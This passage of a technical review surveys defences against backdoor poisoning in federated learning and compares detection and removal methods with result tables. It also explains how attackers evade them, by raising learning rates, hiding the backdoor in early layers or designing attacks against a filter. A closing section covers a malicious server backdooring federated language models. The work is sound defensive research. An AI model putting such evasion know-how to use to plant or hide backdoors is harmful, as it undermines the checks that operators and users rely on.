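| D, only ships | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40, 2.80, 0.40 | 3, 3, 9, 3 | 1 |
| E, malicious | 0.11, 0.12, 0.66, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.48, 2.64, 0.44 | 3, 4, 10, 3 | 1 |

With four classes, the threshold is a quarter of the highest $C_{k,i}$. Since $C_{k,i}$ uses squares, a class passes if its $E$ is more than half the client's largest. The median count is 4, so the server marks D and E, which have counts of 1, as suspicious. Their ratios and output-layer changes are also similar, so they probably end up in the same cluster, and the server excludes both.

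Clustering is supposed to protect clients like D. If D joins a cluster with three honest clients that have mostly ships but enough other images to avoid suspicion, only one client in four is suspicious, and the server accepts them all. If E also joins, two in five are suspicious, and the server rejects all five, including the three it had no reason to suspect. With five unsuspicious clients instead of three, only two in seven are suspicious, and the server accepts all seven, including E.

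The method has trouble here because its measurements mainly reflect how often each label occurs. D learned "ship" from pictures of ships and E learned it partly from a trigger, but random inputs contain neither ships nor the trigger.

The filter can also stop working when most honest clients resemble D. If the median count is 1, the limit for suspicion is 0.5, and the server suspects nobody because every client has at least one class above its own threshold. If the median is 2, a client with one such class is suspicious according to Rieger and colleagues' pseudocode, which includes counts equal to half the median, but not according to their text, which includes only counts below it.

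DeepSight is therefore better suited to word prediction, where few people would use the same five words half the time, than to image tasks with ten classes and very uneven data.

Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight stopped state-of-the-art attacks with a negligible effect on accuracy. It did worse in later tests, and in Fang and Chen's it failed. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 model for 600 rounds, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. With DeepSight in use, a trigger blended into the whole image had an ASR of 37% to 50% at Dirichlet parameters from 0.2 to 0.9. When four of the ten clients were malicious, the ASR was 73.58%.

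FedDefender, by Gill and colleagues, compares neuron activations across the client models. It borrows differential testing from software engineering, where testers run several versions of a program on the same input and investigate any that behave differently. The server feeds the same generated inputs to all the client models and flags a client as potentially malicious if its neurons respond differently from the others'. Activations contain more information than the final probabilities, but client D's activations would probably be unusual too, because training on ships alone changes which features the network responds to. The reported ASR of close to 10% therefore needs to be read together with how similar the honest clients' data were.

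### FreeEagle: starting in the middle of the network

*FREEEAGLE*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, inspects a single model, which in federated learning could be the global model, rather than comparing clients. It splits the network into an early part, which extracts features, and a later part $g$, which turns them into class probabilities. It then generates inputs for $g$ rather than images.

The idea is that $g$ must give the trigger's features priority over the features of other classes. To make this possible, training raises the probability of the attacker's class slightly even when the trigger is absent. The difference may be as small as 0.01 compared with 0.00001, and it varies too much between real images to be a reliable sign. FreeEagle therefore optimises a clear internal representation $h_c$ of each class $c$:

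$$h_c=\arg\min_h\ \ell(g(h),c)+0.005\,\lVert h\rVert_2 .$$

If the split comes after a ReLU, the entries of $h$ cannot be negative. The defender solves the problem twice for each class, averages the two solutions and feeds the result to $g$. Let $A_{cj}$ be the probability of class $j$ for the representation of class $c$. The average probability that the other classes' representations give to class $j$ is

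$$v_j=\frac1P\sum_{c\neq j}A_{cj}.$$

A backdoor should make $v_j$ unusually large for the attacker's class. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ for the first and third quartiles of these values, the anomaly score is

$$S=\left|\frac{\max_j v_j-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}-b\right|,$$

where $b$ is a typical value of the fraction for clean models, 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

Subtracting $b$ matters because a backdoor can also make the fraction unusually small. Cats and dogs look alike, so one of them can have a high $v_j$ even in a clean model. A weak backdoor then adds a second high value, which makes the largest one stand out less. Fu and colleagues show three CIFAR-10 models, where the fraction was 0.962 for the clean model and 3.681 and 0.397 for the two with backdoors. The scores are 0.038, 2.681 and 0.603, so both backdoored models score higher than the clean one.

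Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with detectors that use clean images, including Neural Cleanse and a version of adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) that they adapted for detection. They set each threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms on a group of training models. The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that each method detected.

| Trigger | Classes the trigger affects | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse | ANP |
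|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Blended pattern | All | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Photo filter | All | 85% | 13% | 77% |
| Patch | Selected | 71% | 7% | 62% |
| Blended pattern | Selected | 72% | 2% | 51% |
| Photo filter | Selected | 74% | 2% | 57% |

FreeEagle does particularly well when the trigger affects only selected classes, because it examines every pair of classes separately, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all of them. FreeEagle's results were generally better on GTSRB (76% to 100%), whose 43 classes make an outlier easier to recognise than ten do.

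These detection rates depend on a separate threshold chosen for each combination of dataset, network and trigger. With a single threshold for all of them, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoored models with 4% false alarms, while ANP detected 33% and Neural Cleanse detected 28%.

FreeEagle needs no data to calculate a score, but the defender needs some way to choose the threshold. Fu and colleagues chose it using models they had trained themselves, so they knew which were backdoored. A server without task data could train such models on another dataset, but the best threshold for those models might differ from the best one for its own task.

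Testing each client model separately would also raise more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 4% and independent errors, the chance of flagging at least one of ten clean models in a round is 34%. Client D's model would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged because it is biased towards "ship" even for representations of other classes. Inspecting only the global model reduces this risk because averaging dilutes D's bias. It also saves time, since inspecting each CIFAR-10 model takes about 81 seconds.

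The most effective attack on FreeEagle hid the backdoor in the early part of the network. On GTSRB, when attacker and defender both split the network at the tenth layer, detection fell to 44%, but the backdoor's attack success rate was only about 5%. Fu and colleagues did not test FreeEagle on federated models, and it does not remove the backdoors it finds.

### BackdoorIndicator: planting a marker task

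A server can also add a marker task to the global model before sending it to clients. BackdoorIndicator (2024) does this by training the model on images unrelated to the main task, with artificial labels. The marker task does no harm in normal use. When the clients return their models, the server checks whether they still give the marker images those labels.

Training on an honest client's data should gradually erase the marker, because nothing in that data supports it, but a backdoor with the same target class tends to preserve it. Dai and colleagues explain that triggered images, like the marker images, are unusual for their assigned class, so both tasks teach the model to give unfamiliar inputs the same label. The server measures accuracy on the marker images separately for each class. If accuracy for any class exceeds a limit, the server rejects the client and takes that class to be the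 attacker's target.

Client D could also fail this test. If its model classifies almost every image as a ship, it will do the same for marker images labelled "ship", whether or not it has preserved the marker. More generally, *Coward* (2025) points out that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence, and that training on randomly labelled images makes this bias worse. High accuracy on marker images may therefore have nothing to do with a backdoor.

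An attacker can also remove the marker by using a higher learning rate. In tests by Dai and colleagues, two of whom had developed BackdoorIndicator, raising the malicious client's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the ASR from 43.14% to 80.39% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Some malicious updates also got through early in training, and the ASR reached about 40% before detection became reliable.

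### TrojanDam: occupying the unused part of the network

A filter that catches most malicious updates can still fail during a long attack. In Dai and colleagues' tests of the distributed attack DBA, the filter FreqFed initially caught about 90% of malicious updates, but the attack success rate eventually reached 92.04%. Their own method, TrojanDam, therefore trains the global model in advance to make a backdoor harder to add, rather than trying to identify attackers.

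TrojanDam uses unrelated images to activate neurons that ordinary training rarely changes. Honest clients do little to counteract a backdoor in these neurons, so it survives averaging. Dai and colleagues expect that activating the neurons will make honest clients' updates cancel more of the attacker's changes.

They first tested the idea on a single CIFAR-10 model. After training on a mix of CIFAR-10 and unrelated images, around 800 parameters had a gradient of about 0.07 on ordinary images. After training on only one of the two kinds of image, almost none did. The server needs both kinds but has no task images, so it uses two sets of unrelated images:

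1. It takes 800 images, adds random noise to them and gives them random labels. Dai and colleagues call these flood data. The noise and labels change every round.
2. It takes 300 other images and labels them with the current global model's predictions. These shadow data replace ordinary task images.
3. For each convolution kernel (a small group of weights that detects a pattern), it compares the gradient on both sets with the gradient on the shadow data alone. It selects the kernels with the largest difference, up to 15% of the parameters.
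4. It trains only these kernels and their batch-normalisation weights on both sets, then sends the model to the clients.
5. It limits each returned update to the average size and averages the results.

With $w$ for the parameters during this training and $w_t$ for the original global model, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(w)+0.8\,\lVert w-w_t\rVert_2 ,$$

where the first term is the classification loss on both sets and the second keeps the model close to the original.

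The next table shows ASRs for CIFAR-10. One of the ten clients was malicious in every round, and the unrelated images came from CIFAR-100. The first four attacks lasted 600 rounds and used Neurotoxin, which concentrates the backdoor on parameters that honest clients rarely change. PFedBA, which also optimises the trigger, lasted 100 rounds.

| Backdoor | Size limit only | DeepSight | FLTrust | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
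|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | 79.49% | 42.44% | 76.18% | 46.60% | 10.00% |
| Cars in front of striped walls | 64.42% | 67.40% | 66.51% | 51.84% | 14.92% |
| Rare, unusual images | 67.27% | 53.57% | 56.83% | 18.65% | 12.27% |
| Trigger for one source class | 95.11% | 88.68% | 93.47% | 1.54% | 1.10% |
| Optimised trigger (PFedBA) | 97.47% | 82.68% | 99.93% | 96.57% | 35.97% |

TrojanDam had the lowest ASR in every row and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 points compared with the size limit alone. FLTrust did poorly even though it has clean data. Cao and colleagues had found low ASRs for FLTrust against scaled updates, whereas the attackers here took part in every round and did not depend on large updates.

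TrojanDam treats client D better than the filters do, because the server never decides whether D is malicious. The limit on update size could still reduce D's influence if D's update is larger than average. Uneven data did not weaken the protection much in the tests. With the blended trigger, the ASR was between 8.09% and 16.25% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, and the highest ASR across the three parameters tested was 23.45%.

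Two attacks designed to defeat TrojanDam had little success. An attacker who left the selected kernels unchanged reached an ASR of 19.74%, and one who submitted very large updates reached 18.9%. Without the limit on update size, the second attack reached 52.47%, so preparing the model is not enough by itself.

The choice of unrelated images matters more. When Chameleon was used to plant a blended trigger, the attack success rate was 23% to 29% with varied photographs as flood data, 56% to 63% with random noise, and 65% to 72% with handwritten characters. Noise is enough for DeepSight's comparisons, but TrojanDam needs images with many different visual features.

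The protection also wears off if the attack continues. Dai and colleagues recorded the first round in which the ASR reached 35%:

| Flood images | Round when ASR reached 35% | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.02% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.62% |
| 600 | 1,990 | 87.02% |
| 800 | 2,104 | 86.67% |

Accuracy was 90.18% without an attack. If the attack started in round 430, as in the main tests, 800 images delayed it by almost 1,700 rounds but did not stop it. Most of that delay came from the first 400 images, but accuracy kept falling as the server added more. In the main tests, the server started TrojanDam 30 rounds before the attacks, so the results are about preventing a backdoor, not removing one already in the global model.

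## Where the data assumptions fail

A method that needs no clean labels may still need things a federated server often lacks, such as the identities of the attackers or a copy of every client's model. The table lists what each main method needs once its settings are chosen.

| Method | Real data on the server | Labels | Attackers' identities | Past models or updates | Individual client models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
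| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD | Clean task images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Neural Cleanse | Clean task images | For the repair | No | No | No |
| FLTrust | About 100 clean task examples | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FedDF | Unlabelled images and a validation set | For the validation set | No | No | Yes |
| FedRAD, RKD | Unlabelled images | No | No | No | Yes |
| MultiKD | Clean task graphs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
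| Unlearning, Wu and colleagues | Unlabelled task data | No | Yes | Every client's total updates | Yes |
| Randomising and distilling, Pang and colleagues | Unlabelled images | No | No | No | No |
| Channel pruning, Zheng and colleagues | None | No | No | No | No |
| SCRUB-FL | 500 clean task images | Yes | No | No | No |
| FRED with I-BAU | Related images, to train a GAN | No | No | No | No |
| DENSE | None | No | No | No | Yes |
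| FilterFL | None | No | No | A clean previous global model | Yes |
| FLIP | None, but clients search their own images | On the clients | No | No | No |
| DeepSight, FedDefender | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| FreeEagle | None, except to set the threshold | For the threshold | No | No | No |
| BackdoorIndicator | Unrelated images | Artificial | No | No | Yes |
| TrojanDam | Unrelated images | Artificial | No | No | To limit update sizes |

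Channel pruning is the only method that needs nothing from any column, and Zheng and colleagues tested it on single models, not federated ones.

### Labels that stop training and choose settings

Lin and colleagues held back 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set as a validation set for deciding when FedDF should stop distilling. These 5,000 images are twice as many as NAD used for its repair. The server stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for 1,000 steps.

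A server could probably do without this stopping rule and fix the number of steps in advance, since 100 steps already gave satisfactory results in a test on CIFAR-100. The labels mattered far more for discarding failed client models. With VGG-9 networks, FedAvg reached 78.34% accuracy after 100 rounds when the server discarded models that did no better than chance, but only 7.52% when it kept them. A server without labels might still recognise some failed models, such as those that assign every image to the same class, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

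The "public" data in distillation experiments also often come from the task itself. For text classification, Lin and colleagues used half of the original training set as unlabelled data. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) divides the MNIST digits into 65,000 for the clients, 4,000 for the public set and 1,000 for testing. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) uses the CIFAR-100 training images as both private and public data. It reports that no unlabelled collection was both similar enough and large enough for good accuracy, and acknowledges that this set-up is unrealistic. If researchers could not find suitable proxy data for a standard benchmark, a hospital network may not find any.

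Other settings can depend on clean data too, including FilterFL's threshold and the weight of SCRUB-FL's forgetting loss. Wehbi and colleagues set that weight by experiment.

### Where a server could get a clean set

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the clean images for their defence could come from a trusted client, public data or users who volunteer some of their own. They limit these images to between 1% and 4% of the training data, arguing that a server with many more could train the model by itself.

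Collecting some clean data seems feasible for many tasks. A trusted client is a convenient source, but when client data are uneven, its examples may come mostly from one or two classes. FLTrust tolerated moderate bias of this kind but failed under severe bias. Examples volunteered by many clients would form a more balanced set, provided the operator can verify their labels.

### Proxy data with the wrong classes or the wrong appearance

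Proxy data can preserve accuracy even if it lacks the task's classes. Lin and colleagues distilled CIFAR-100 models on ImageNet photographs after removing every class whose name overlapped with one in CIFAR-100. Their method, FedDF, still worked, and it did best when the two datasets had similar numbers of classes. One per cent of the photographs, about half as many images as a client held, was enough for reasonably good accuracy.

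Backdoor removal is more sensitive to mismatched data. When Pang and colleagues used traffic signs in place of CIFAR-10 images, one attack still had a success rate of 83.89%. But traffic signs differ from CIFAR-10 images in both appearance and classes, so the result does not separate their effects. Neither study measured how missing classes alone affect a backdoor.

A comparison by Huang and colleagues better isolates the effect of appearance. Their clients had handwritten digits from MNIST, and the server had photographed house numbers from SVHN, which contain the same ten digits. Two of the defences, FLTrust and Sageflow, used the house numbers. Sageflow checks how confident and accurate each client's model is on them. RFA, which takes a geometric median of the client models, used none of the server's data.

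The table gives accuracy with 40% malicious clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Without an attack, the undefended model had 99.41%.

| Attack | FLTrust | Sageflow | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed to one similar class | 11.35% | 99.03% | 99.10% |
| Labels changed to random classes | 70.09% | 98.75% | 99.06% |
| Random parameters | 11.35% | 96.75% | 95.40% |
| Min-Sum, a harmful update close to the honest ones | 12.99% | 92.85% | 94.39% |

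MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a model with 11.35% accuracy probably labels every digit a 1. The server's data seems a more likely cause than the attackers, because when malicious clients changed labels to random classes, FLTrust had 70.09% accuracy with 40% malicious clients but only 11.35% with 20%. The server's update, learned from house numbers, probably points in a largely unrelated direction to honest updates learned from handwriting, which would make the trust scores a poor guide to which clients are honest. The server also trained for 20 passes over its data, which may have made its update very long, and FLTrust rescales every client's update to that length.

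Sageflow worked much better with the same images, so how a defence uses its proxy data can matter as much as how well the data match the task. Still, RFA had similar or better accuracy in three of the four rows without any data. These attacks were designed to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor. Huang and colleagues also did not run FLTrust with matching digits.

### Poisoned public data

An attacker who can add pictures to a public collection could put the trigger in the server's proxy data. Distillation takes its labels from the client models, so a triggered image mainly does harm if some of those models respond to the trigger. (Ma's attack is an exception, because it uses images that a clean teacher already misclassifies.)

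Suppose nine honest clients give a triggered image a logit of 6 for its true class and 1 for the attacker's class, while a malicious tenth client gives 1 and 60. The mean logits are 5.5 and 6.9, so the student learns to give the attacker's class a probability of about 80%. The medians are 6 and 1, so a student trained on them learns the true class. FedRAD's median can expose the malicious client here because the public data contains the trigger, which it could not do with clean images. This works only until the backdoor spreads through the global model to the honest clients.

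The most direct measurement comes from Wu and colleagues, who found a 10% limit for triggered distillation images on MNIST, which would be 250 images for a server with 2,500. To reach that limit without knowing which images the server will choose, an attacker would have to alter a tenth of the whole collection, or 10,000 images out of 100,000. However, Wu and colleagues had already subtracted the attacker's updates, and the limit might be lower for a harder task.

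*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) considers a related threat in which malicious clients alter less than 1% of their own unlabelled data to make the global model misclassify chosen examples. Because those clients train on the altered data, the results do not show how much poison a server's public collection can contain.

### Secure aggregation

Client models can reveal information about the data behind them, so some federated systems hide them from the server. In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One of them adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. If client $k$ has the value $v_k$ and shares the number $r_{kj}$ with client $j$, it sends

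$$v_k+\sum_{j>k} r_{kj}-\sum_{j<k} r_{jk}.$$

Suppose three clients have the values 3, 5 and 10, and the shared numbers are $r_{12}=20$, $r_{13}=7$ and $r_{23}=-9$. They send 30, −24 and 12. These add up to 18, the correct total, but reveal none of the three values. In FedAvg, each client first multiplies its parameters by its number of examples.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect an unusual update nor trace it to a client. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has access to every update, and every method with "Yes" in the last column of the first table also requires this access.

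The methods that still run with only the average are fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse, randomising and distilling, channel pruning, FRED, FLIP and FreeEagle. SCRUB-FL also runs this way, because its server only averages the clients' classifiers and generators. FLTrust, FedRAD, RKD, MultiKD, DENSE, DeepSight, FedDefender, BackdoorIndicator and unlearning cannot run this way without changes.

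FedDF does not work with secure aggregation as designed, but a small change might make it compatible. It needs only the mean of the clients' logits, so clients could compute logits on images from the server and add them up securely. For 10,000 images and ten classes, each client would send 100,000 numbers, compared with about 11 million parameters for ResNet-18. The same change would not work for FedRAD, because the server cannot compute its median from a sum. The change would also let malicious clients make up logits without training a model to produce them. *Logit Poisoning Attack* examines this threat on FedDF and two other distillation methods.

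FilterFL could still use its first two stages, which compare only the old and new global models. If those stages reconstructed a trigger, the server could not identify which clients to exclude and would have to discard the whole round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten clients at random each round, only about a third of rounds contain no attacker.

Limits on update size are easier to preserve, and TrojanDam depends on one. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that clients can use range proofs to show that their updates are within a limit without revealing them, though efficient proofs were still a research problem. The server would have to set the limit without seeing the size of each update. The same survey notes that researchers had approximated the geometric median with several rounds of secure aggregation, but that nobody knew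 in general which other robust rules were compatible with it. In Dao and colleagues' tests, the geometric median did not help against a fixed patch, with an ASR of 81.0% compared with 58.2% for FedAvg.

Another compromise is to reveal averages of small groups. *SAFELearning* (2021) assigns clients to random groups, uses secure aggregation within each, and checks the results for outliers. It reports much better robustness against an adaptive backdoor attack. But grouping causes problems for methods that rely on an honest majority. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 65% of ten-member groups contain at least one attacker, compared with about 41% of five-member groups. Averaging within a group also weakens the signal that a filter must detect.

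### What BackFed tests

BackFed by Dao and colleagues comes closest to a shared test for servers without clean data. It gives the server no validation set and keeps each defence's original settings where possible. The attack begins after the model has converged.

The main comparison covers 13 defences, mostly filters and robust averages. Two of them, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator, inspect models using generated or unrelated inputs. The table gives their ASRs on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

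| Attack | FedAvg | DeepSight | BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 68.2% | 81.6% |
| Patch divided among attackers (DBA) | 37.8% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| Rare, unusual images | 46.6% | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 96.9% | 17.2% |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSight caught between 1.2% and 16.6% of the malicious models, far too few to stop most attacks. The fixed patch had a higher ASR under DeepSight than with no defence, possibly because removing honest clients gives any attacker the filter misses a larger share of the average.

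BackdoorIndicator's low figures should also be read with caution. Against the last four attacks, it caught 93.5% to 100% of malicious models, but only 13% to 14% of the models it rejected were malicious. Rejecting every client would give similar results, catching 100% of malicious models with about 15% of rejections correct, because rounds with an attacker average about 1.5 malicious clients out of ten. BackdoorIndicator therefore seems to have rejected nearly all clients in those rounds, which can stop a backdoor but also stops the model from learning.

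The benchmark also affects how to interpret earlier results. DBA was weaker than a fixed patch of the same size because randomly selected attackers rarely contributed their pieces together. Without any defence, DBA's ASR was 0.2% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Stopping DBA under random selection is therefore a fairly easy test. Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code. The code for one attack, 3DFed, calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which made DeepSight look worse than it was.

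The main comparison does not include FLTrust, FLIP, FilterFL, TrojanDam, unlearning or any defence based on distillation or synthetic data.

### What "Hammer and Anvil" tests

The fully informed attacker that defeated fine-tuning in Fenaux and colleagues' tests also defeated six other defences. One malicious client in 20 pushed the attack success rate above 50% for Krum and for a limit on update size. It took two malicious clients to do the same for FLAME and for two versions of a median of group averages, and four for Multi-Metrics.

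The combinations of fine-tuning with a filter were more robust, but attacks designed against them still did more damage than known attacks. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on CIFAR-10 with eight malicious clients.

| Filter used with fine-tuning | Four known attacks | Designed attack, IID data | Designed attack, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 3.18–3.93% | 13.66% | 12.63% |
| Krum | 3.61–21.69% | 26.87% | 19.94% |
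| Multi-Metrics | 3.10–3.84% | 35.51% | 37.89% |

Against Multi-Metrics, the designed attack was about nine times as successful as the known ones. This is a reason to doubt the low ASRs of RKD, FilterFL and other defences tested only against known attacks. Uneven data made little difference to the ASR but lowered accuracy to between 70.14% and 74.31%.

The study covers CIFAR-10 and MNIST. All the combinations use clean data, and Fenaux and colleagues did not test distillation without labels, unlearning, synthetic data or trigger inversion. The two studies leave most substitutes for clean data without an independent test.

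### Language models and larger networks

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. BackFed uses networks with fewer than 20 million parameters. It supports two language models, ALBERT for classifying the sentiment of tweets and an LSTM for predicting the next word, but its main comparison of defences uses only images. Lin and colleagues tested FedDF's accuracy on DistilBERT, a compact language model, without an attacker. Wu and colleagues removed a backdoor from DistilBERT, but they knew who the attacker was. Fenaux and colleagues leave text and audio to future work.

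Several methods would need redesigning for large language models. If each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 counted as a class, FilterFL would have to cover 2.5 billion combinations of patterns and images in one pass. Text also consists of separate words or word pieces, so a server cannot adjust a trigger in tiny steps as it can with pixels. Generators such as the one in DENSE are trained with a loss that matches statistics from batch-normalisation layers, which most language models do not have. That loss may not be necessary, since DENSE's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point without it.

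Larger models also raise the question of whether clients can trust the server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies federated question answering with large language models when the server is the attacker. The server extracts information about the clients' data from their gradients and plants a backdoor with no data of its own. Secure aggregation did not prevent this, because the combined gradients still revealed enough information and nothing stopped the server from changing the final model. Protocols that let clients verify the server's work could help, but they still require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters. None of the server-side defences in the first table protects against such a server, because the server runs them.
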